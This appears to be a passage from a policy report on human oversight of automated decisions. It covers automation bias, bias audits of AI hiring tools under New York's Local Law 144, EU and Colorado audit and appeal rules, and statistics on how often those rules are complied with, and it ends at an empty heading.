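**Training.** *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported in 2017 that training people about automation bias and prompting them to verify outputs had had little success. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before selecting candidates. These participants selected candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

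**Planted errors.** By 2017, exposing people to automation failures had also shown little success. Planting errors is therefore easier to defend as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it.

Researchers have tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Deciding first can help only if reviewers remain willing to change their minds. If the clinicians in the knee study had always kept their unaided answers, they would have avoided being misled 132 times but missed 833 corrections.

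**Workload limits.** Green, whose survey of oversight policies is discussed below, told the Financial Times that overseers handle many cases on tight schedules (Ford School, 2025). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Both points make limiting caseloads sensible, but none of the experiments here varied the workload, so its effect is unknown.

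BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which showing people several ratings instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. In a trial with clinicians from 13 US states, summarised in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), biased AI reduced accuracy and image-based explanations did not restore it.

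**Withholding weak advice.** In a simulation, Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They assumed that clinicians would then return to their unaided answers. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding predictions helped only when the human outperformed the AI.

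### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2022) surveyed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do this effectively. If people cannot, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, which could refuse approval. For example, a housing department that planned to have an officer check each refusal would need evidence that officers catch enough of the software's mistakes without adding too many of their own.

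*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies that gives Green some support. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the humans and improved it where the AI was not. This is consistent with the fact that the more often a system is right, the more chances reviewers have to override a correct answer.

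Human review sometimes works well. The knee clinicians beat both the AI and their own unaided performance. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a similar benefit at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using 58,765 real vacancies from 2023 to 2025. Recruiters working alone produced candidate lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched themselves. But the recruiters chose when to use the AI, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others. The site also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, and the study measured gender balance, not whether the candidates suited the job.

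Green asks for evidence and would presumably accept these successes as evidence, so they do not refute Green's argument. A stronger reply is that waiting for evidence can do harm. The clinicians made more than three times as many mistakes without the AI as with it, so keeping such a tool out of use until its oversight was proven would have harmed patients. A limited pilot is a reasonable compromise. For example, Amsterdam's trial of its welfare-fraud model produced the kind of comparison with human caseworkers that Green's approach requires.

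Any such trial needs a definition of success. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer one that came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
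- Error detection: a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: a person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

In the formula, error detection needs a high d, and synergy also needs a low f. Gaube and colleagues argue that success depends on the overseers' skills and motivation, on technology that makes errors visible, and on an organisation that provides time and clear responsibilities. They also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who look for patterns over weeks and those who enforce legal duties.

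The framework is a guide to designing and documenting oversight, and it comes with no evidence that organisations that follow it make fewer errors. It also does not specify what should happen where effective oversight is impossible. Under Green's proposal, an agency in that position could not rely on human oversight to justify adopting the algorithm.

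## Audits of AI systems

An audit can reveal patterns across thousands of decisions that a recruiter reviewing one application at a time would miss. An auditor could also measure how many of the software's mistakes recruiters catch, which is the kind of evidence Green asked for.

An audit needs a standard to compare the system with, access to the system or its results, an auditor, a report, and some consequence if the findings are bad. For the hiring software, the work might go like this:

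1. The auditor and the employer agree on the scope, such as which version of the software, which jobs and which months.
2. They turn a principle into a standard that the auditor can test. "Treat women fairly" might become "women reach the cut-off at least 80% as often as men".
3. The auditor obtains the data and looks for gaps in them.
4. The auditor runs the tests and works out whether chance could explain any differences.
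5. The auditor reports the results, including anything the data could not settle.
6. Someone with authority over the software decides what to change, and the auditor tests it again.

The second test is important because correcting one bias can create another, as Amsterdam discovered.

An auditor's access limits what the report can explain. An auditor who sees only the scores might learn that women score lower, but would need to examine the software to learn that it marks down career breaks. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future laws give auditors broader access where feasible. For example, a company could let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection without revealing the model's internal parameters.

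### Insiders, hired firms and uninvited outsiders

A company's own staff can audit a system before anyone uses it. Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a framework for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The auditors first define the system's purpose and the harm it could do, then map who built it and whom it affects. They collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, and rank possible failures by likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles and help decide whether to fix, launch or drop the system.

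Internal auditors can see code and training data that a company would rarely show to outsiders. But they work for the company, which can ignore their report or keep it private.

The framework is an example of ethics-based auditing, which checks an organisation against ethical principles, often its own. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through such an audit. The main difficulties were familiar management problems, such as applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding which systems the audit covered and measuring actual outcomes.

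An ethics-based audit can check whether a company keeps its published promises, and it can cover matters that the law leaves out. But vague principles make the audit easier to pass. If an employer has promised only to "respect applicants", an auditor would struggle to find a breach.

Audit firms hired by a company are more independent than its own staff, but they need its cooperation and usually its money. Outsiders who audit without an invitation need neither, but they can test only the systems they can access. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' commercial gender classification software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

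Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three had released new versions of their software, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The comparison suggests that bad publicity was enough to make the named companies act, though five companies are too few to be sure. The method also suited software that anyone could try with a photograph, whereas an outsider cannot easily feed thousands of applications into an employer's private hiring system.

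### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires the best-known compulsory audit of AI. Employers may not use an automated tool to assess applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and, at least 10 business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

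The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. For example, an employer that rejects every applicant who scores under 60 needs an audit. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it describes the score as one of three equally important factors, even if its recruiters follow the score in practice. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer can benefit from overstating the role of human judgement.

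DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) makes the auditor calculate results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the department also requires results for combinations of the two, such as Black women. There are two basic measures:

selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ people in that group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

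If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84.

Many people compare this number with the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. It is a rule of thumb, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination. It also ignores the size of the groups. If an employer selects five of 10 men and three of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but changing two decisions would have made the selection rates equal.

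Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad audit result. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, handles those complaints.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. This can hide disparities in who advances, the decision that matters most to applicants. If 750 of 1,500 men and 750 of 1,500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer advances only the top 600 scorers, 400 men and 200 women, women advance at half the rate of men. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure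 disparities across the whole range of scores.

### How missing data change the result

Applicants can usually decline to state their sex or race, and the auditor excludes those who decline from the ratios. If another 40 people had applied in the first example without recording their sex, and the software had selected 16 of them, the published ratio would still be 0.84.

If the 16 selected were men and the 24 rejected were women, the real totals would be 66 of 116 men selected and 42 of 124 women, or rates of about 0.57 and 0.34. The impact ratio for women would then fall to about 0.60. If the 16 were women and the 24 were men, women would have the higher selection rate, and the impact ratio for men would be about 0.81. The published audit is therefore consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or a slight one for men.

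Gerchick and colleagues use a simpler calculation to show how much a published ratio could change. They assume that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, hold the other groups' rates constant, and calculate the highest and lowest possible results. For the women here, the lowest selection rate would be 42 of 140, or 0.30. Dividing that by the men's rate of 0.50 again gives a ratio of 0.60.

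The department does not let auditors guess people's sex or race when that information is missing, for example from their names. This keeps wrong guesses out of the data, but the uncertainty from the missing information remains. The employer must publish how many people had unknown characteristics, but need not say how many of them the software selected. Publishing that second number would take little effort and would narrow the range of possible results.

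### What employers have published

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, five months after enforcement began. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues could measure how many employers visibly complied, but not how many of the remaining 95% or so broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent their notices by email or hidden the audit in an obscure part of their website. The researchers call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because they do not know whether the law applied.

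An employer also has a reason not to publish a bad audit, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. Such a case could cost far more than the penalty for breaking Local Law 144, which Wright and colleagues calculate has a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for one continuing violation. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, which may help explain why nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

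Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The audits they did find had several problems:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits missing race or sex data for some applicants | 83% |
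| Audits with no identifiable date on which the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| Audits with no identifiable job or position | 62% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Reports that used test data | 16% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest rate. Auditors had interpreted the rules differently, mostly about which groups could serve as the comparison.

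The 53% figure can be consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, covering sexes, racial groups and combinations of them. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some low ratios will therefore be chance results in small groups. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

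Missing data make the published ratios less certain than they appear. Where audits disclosed how many people had unknown characteristics, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts everyone with unknown characteristics in one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure seems more realistic, though people who withhold their race or sex may well differ from those who state it.

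Test data are a more basic problem. The department allows auditors to use them when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but sets no requirements for how to create them. One auditor gave fictional applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores will produce similar results for every group, however the software treats real applicants.

Real data can mislead too, because the department lets auditors combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. If the auditor adds other employers' records for 4,900 men and 4,900 women, with half of each group selected, the ratio rises to 0.99. Gerchick and colleagues found that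 reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to repeat the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

Some companies made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

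### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these included doubts about the auditors' independence, data and methods, and about where employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

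The 17 were possible violations, and nobody has tested them in a hearing. But the comparison may also understate the problem. All 32 companies had published something, so the sample left out any employer that ignored the law completely.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would only partly solve the problem, because applicants rarely know how a company scored them, let alone whether it gave the score more weight than any other factor.

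In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could help, but the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted it when deciding on possible violations.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to complain, track complaints and use technical experts, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

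A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in 2026 with more money and a more aggressive approach. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, but had only 409 in post. He listed many enforcement actions, including some against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advised clients to list their automated hiring tools and expect tougher investigations.

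The department's capacity and stated priorities had changed, but there seems to have been no public penalty or settlement under Local Law 144 by then. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees but does not change enforcement. A better sign of stronger enforcement would be the department looking for employers that use these tools and have published nothing.

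### Two European designs

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's faults. Article 37 requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify, so a company cannot avoid an audit by describing its practices differently. The company must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions.

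The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to fundamental rights. The auditor's report must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends specific changes and a timetable for making them. Within a month, the company must say how it will make the changes, or explain why it won't and describe what it will do instead. The company sends the reports to regulators and publishes them with confidential details removed. The Commission can fine companies that break their duties up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

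The standard "reduce systemic risks" is closer to a principle than to an impact ratio, so two competent auditors could reach different opinions on the same recommendation algorithm. The Act also leaves out most hiring software. It covers LinkedIn as a very large platform, but not the programs employers use to score applications.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If the system fails, the provider may not put it on the EU market.

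For hiring software, however, the provider conducts the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the software as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. The provider must repeat the assessment if it later changes the software substantially.

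Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, especially where the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. AI systems in products such as medical devices go through the assessment procedures for those products, which often also involve an outside body.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | AI Act, hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the rules apply | Employer | European Commission | Provider |
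| Who examines the system | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Provider |
| When | Every year | At least every year | Before sale and after substantial changes |
| Form of the result | Rates and ratios | Opinion with recommendations | Declaration of conformity |
| Duty after a bad result | None under this law | Follow recommendations or justify refusing | Correct the system before sale |

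The AI Act provides for stronger consequences but less independent assessment. Providers judge whether their own software conforms, and they have an incentive to find that it does because they want to sell it. The public will not see the technical documentation behind a provider's declaration of conformity. Authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines, so the system depends on their checking enough providers. They will have no experience enforcing these duties for hiring software until after the duties take effect in December 2027.

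A conformity assessment also happens too early to catch every problem. The software might treat men and women equally at the cut-off the provider tested, but not at the one an employer later chooses. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to collect information on performance after sale and deployers to monitor the system, but it does not require employers to publish yearly ratios, as the New York law does. The EU could reasonably have included the same requirement.

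### Who pays the auditor

Under both Local Law 144 and Article 37, the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor. In New York, the software vendor may commission the audit instead. An auditor who reports unfavorable findings risks losing next year's contract, and a client can look for a firm whose methods are more likely to produce the result it wants. Market concentration may add to this pressure, since three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

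Both laws have rules to protect auditors' independence. DCWP excludes people who work for the employer or vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. But it does not approve auditors, and its definition evidently does not count the audit fee as a disqualifying interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. Article 37 goes further by barring auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, from selling the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and from auditing it for more than 10 years in a row. These rules limit how a company can reward its auditor, but the company can still replace the auditor.

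Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat usually hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

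New York could copy this by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of the calculations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Chimney measurements are also easier to repeat than hiring audits. Two auditors with the same hiring data could honestly get different ratios, so the city would first have to set rules on comparison groups, missing data and test data.

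### What an audit without a pass mark can achieve

Local Law 144 relies on people reacting to information. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to buy better tools to attract applicants. But an applicant who needs a job may have no realistic alternative, and the employer does not have to offer a human assessment unless another law requires it. Wright and colleagues also point out that no law makes employers publish the bias of their human recruiters. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the software therefore cannot tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer.

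The law may influence employers more than applicants. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This shows that publicity can have an effect without a pass mark, but it is hard to call that effect a success, because applicants may have gained only if the tools were biased. They may have lost if employers gave up a fair tool and returned to biased recruiters, and there would be no audit to reveal the loss.

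Audit results could also become evidence under laws that do prohibit unequal outcomes. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. The law does not formally require an audit, whereas New York's Local Law 144 requires one but sets no standard for the results. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits, but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues. That gives employers a reason to test their software, though they can still choose which tests to run and which results to show.

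The obvious reform, making 0.8 the pass mark, would adopt a number that is losing federal support. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that a June 2026 opinion from the US Justice Department found the Uniform Guidelines' approach to unequal outcomes inconsistent with federal employment law. The federal personnel office has removed references to the guidelines from its rules, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of its own version, with a projected date of November 2026 according to the National Law Review. EEOC (2026) has separately proposed ending the workforce reports from which Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories. The city could write its own threshold and categories, since its human rights law does not depend on the federal guidelines.

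A fixed ratio would still be a poor pass mark on its own. Software that picked applicants at random would usually pass if the groups were large enough, but it would be useless for finding good candidates. A useful tool might fail because of three or four decisions in a small group. Employers would also have a stronger reason to choose the period, jobs or data that gave the best number. Local Law 144 requires no figures for age, disability or pregnancy, so a tool could pass while rejecting every applicant over 50.

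It would be better to treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate. The employer would then have to show that the scores predict job performance and that no equally good method would exclude fewer people. If it could not show both, it would have to stop using the tool. This would cost more than calculating a ratio, and the city would need staff who could judge the employer's evidence.

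## Appeals against automated decisions

An audit may show that hiring software rejects too many women, but it does not reverse any of those rejections. Anyone who wants a different result usually has to file an appeal and pursue it.

### The stages of an appeal

The applicant who scored 58 has to get through five stages:

1. She learns that software scored her application.
2. She gets reasons that are specific enough to argue with.
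3. Someone at the employer looks at her case again.
4. If the employer stands by the rejection, an independent body examines it.
5. The employer carries out the result, for example by interviewing her.

A failure at an early stage usually undermines the later ones. As in North Carolina, people who do not know that software contributed to a decision have little reason to question it. An applicant who gets no reasons can say only that she disagrees, which gives the reviewer nothing new to consider. If the review takes four months, the employer may have filled the post by the time the reviewer rules in her favour.

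The losses also multiply, so if 80% of people get through each of the five stages, only about 33% get through all of them. If only 10% get usable reasons, even an excellent tribunal will do little for the other 90%.

### Getting reasons: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain solely automated decisions but does not mention giving them reasons. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers long debated whether that amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

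The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

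The court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Otherwise, people could not effectively contest the decision. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result.

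An employer might therefore tell the applicant that she would have passed if her career break had been under six months. She could reply that she was on parental leave. But she would not learn from this kind of explanation whether career breaks predict anything about the job, which she might need to know to show that the rule is unfair.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also found that Austria's general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

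An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had told her enough. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after that ruling and left the Vienna court to apply its answer. Few people would pursue a €10 contract through that much litigation. The proceedings concerned only the second stage and did not settle whether the refusal was wrong.

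### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK won a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, which include scores that someone else draws on strongly, as in SCHUFA. A job applicant may not have that right if the recruiter gives the score some weight but makes an independent judgment.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* only requires the decision to be made "on the basis of" the system's output, so a recruiter's involvement does not remove the right.

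Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not entitle rejected job applicants to a review of the decision. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, proposes that a person first get an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority could act against the employer, but the rejection might still stand.

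The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the equivalent GDPR right overshadows it.

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the EU's postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to apply formally. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right depends on this classification, so it may have no effect until December 2027.

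### Complaints about online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives people a more complete way to appeal when a platform restricts their posts or accounts. The platform must tell them about the restriction and how to challenge it. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a January 2026 question about how the Commission enforces that rule.

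Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Hughes (2026), who heads one of these bodies, explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that they must be independent and charge users little or nothing. Platforms pay most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but the rulings are not binding, unlike those of Meta's own Oversight Board on individual posts. People can also use both routes to complain that a platform has left harmful content up.

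In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the European Commission reported that users had appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These figures combine decisions by software and by human moderators.

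More recent figures come from one of the outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It had decided more than 10,000 by the end of the period:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
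| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre makes a default decision when a platform does not send it the disputed content. It overturned 59% of decisions in cases where it could review the content. If default decisions were included, users would have won 88% of the time, although nobody had examined most of their cases.

Account suspensions were the worst affected. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Some platforms replied that they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. When a suspended user wins by default, the centre rules without assessing the suspension, and the platform can ignore the ruling.

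Complainants who reach the last stage may still not get a remedy. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares early reports from five dispute bodies. At one of them, User Rights in Berlin, 69% of complainants against TikTok and 53% of those against LinkedIn eventually got what they wanted, compared with less than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so both employers would gain from wider use of the system. Appeals Centre Europe still does not receive consistent data on whether platforms follow its rulings.

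### Colorado's two laws

Colorado took a different approach in 2024, when it passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and health care. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Appeals would have been a way to correct errors that these duties failed to prevent.

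Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 legislative session and in a special session that year. In April 2026 xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the law, arguing that parts of it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department then moved to join the case. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation of AI, describes the act as a prime target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

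The legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which senators introduced on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed on 14 May, according to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June and never did. The new law drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes. It mostly keeps rights to information and review.

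The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in which software is more than a trivial factor. An employer must give notice that it uses such software, but a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for two things.

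One is the right to correct inaccurate personal data, which does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the software recorded two years of experience instead of five, she can have the figure corrected, but she cannot use this right to change her score of 58.

The other is "meaningful human review and reconsideration". By law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not default to the system's output. The definition sets no minimum time per case. More importantly, the employer has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the employer doesn't provide one, nothing in these provisions requires it to apply the corrected experience figure to a new decision.

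The law does not define "commercially reasonable". At 20 minutes each, reviewing 100 rejections would take about 33 hours, while reviewing all 2,400 in the hiring example would take 800. An employer could argue that 800 hours is unreasonable, which would make the right weakest where the software had affected the most people. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify these rights, and could prevent this outcome by requiring employers to budget for reviews when they adopt the software.

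Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must generally give the company 60 days to do so before taking action. It can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature provided $46,190 for the work, which it assumed would take 0.4 of a full-time post. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a contract cannot shield a developer or deployer from the cost of its own discrimination.

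The law also has large exemptions. For most decisions other than employment, it exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including hospitals and health insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could still delay the start date, although EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of the suit moot.

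The European and Colorado rules fail at different stages:

| Stage | GDPR | AI Act | Digital Services Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes, under Article 26 | Yes, with each restriction | Yes, but a public notice is enough |
| Reasons | On request | On request | With the restriction | Within 30 days of a refusal |
| Second look | Human at the company | No right | Platform, not by software alone | Human, if commercially reasonable |
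| Outside body | Data protection authority or court | Market surveillance authority | Dispute body or court | Attorney general |
| Individual remedy | Court can order one | None under Article 86 | Dispute body can only recommend one | None under this law |

### Medicare Advantage denials

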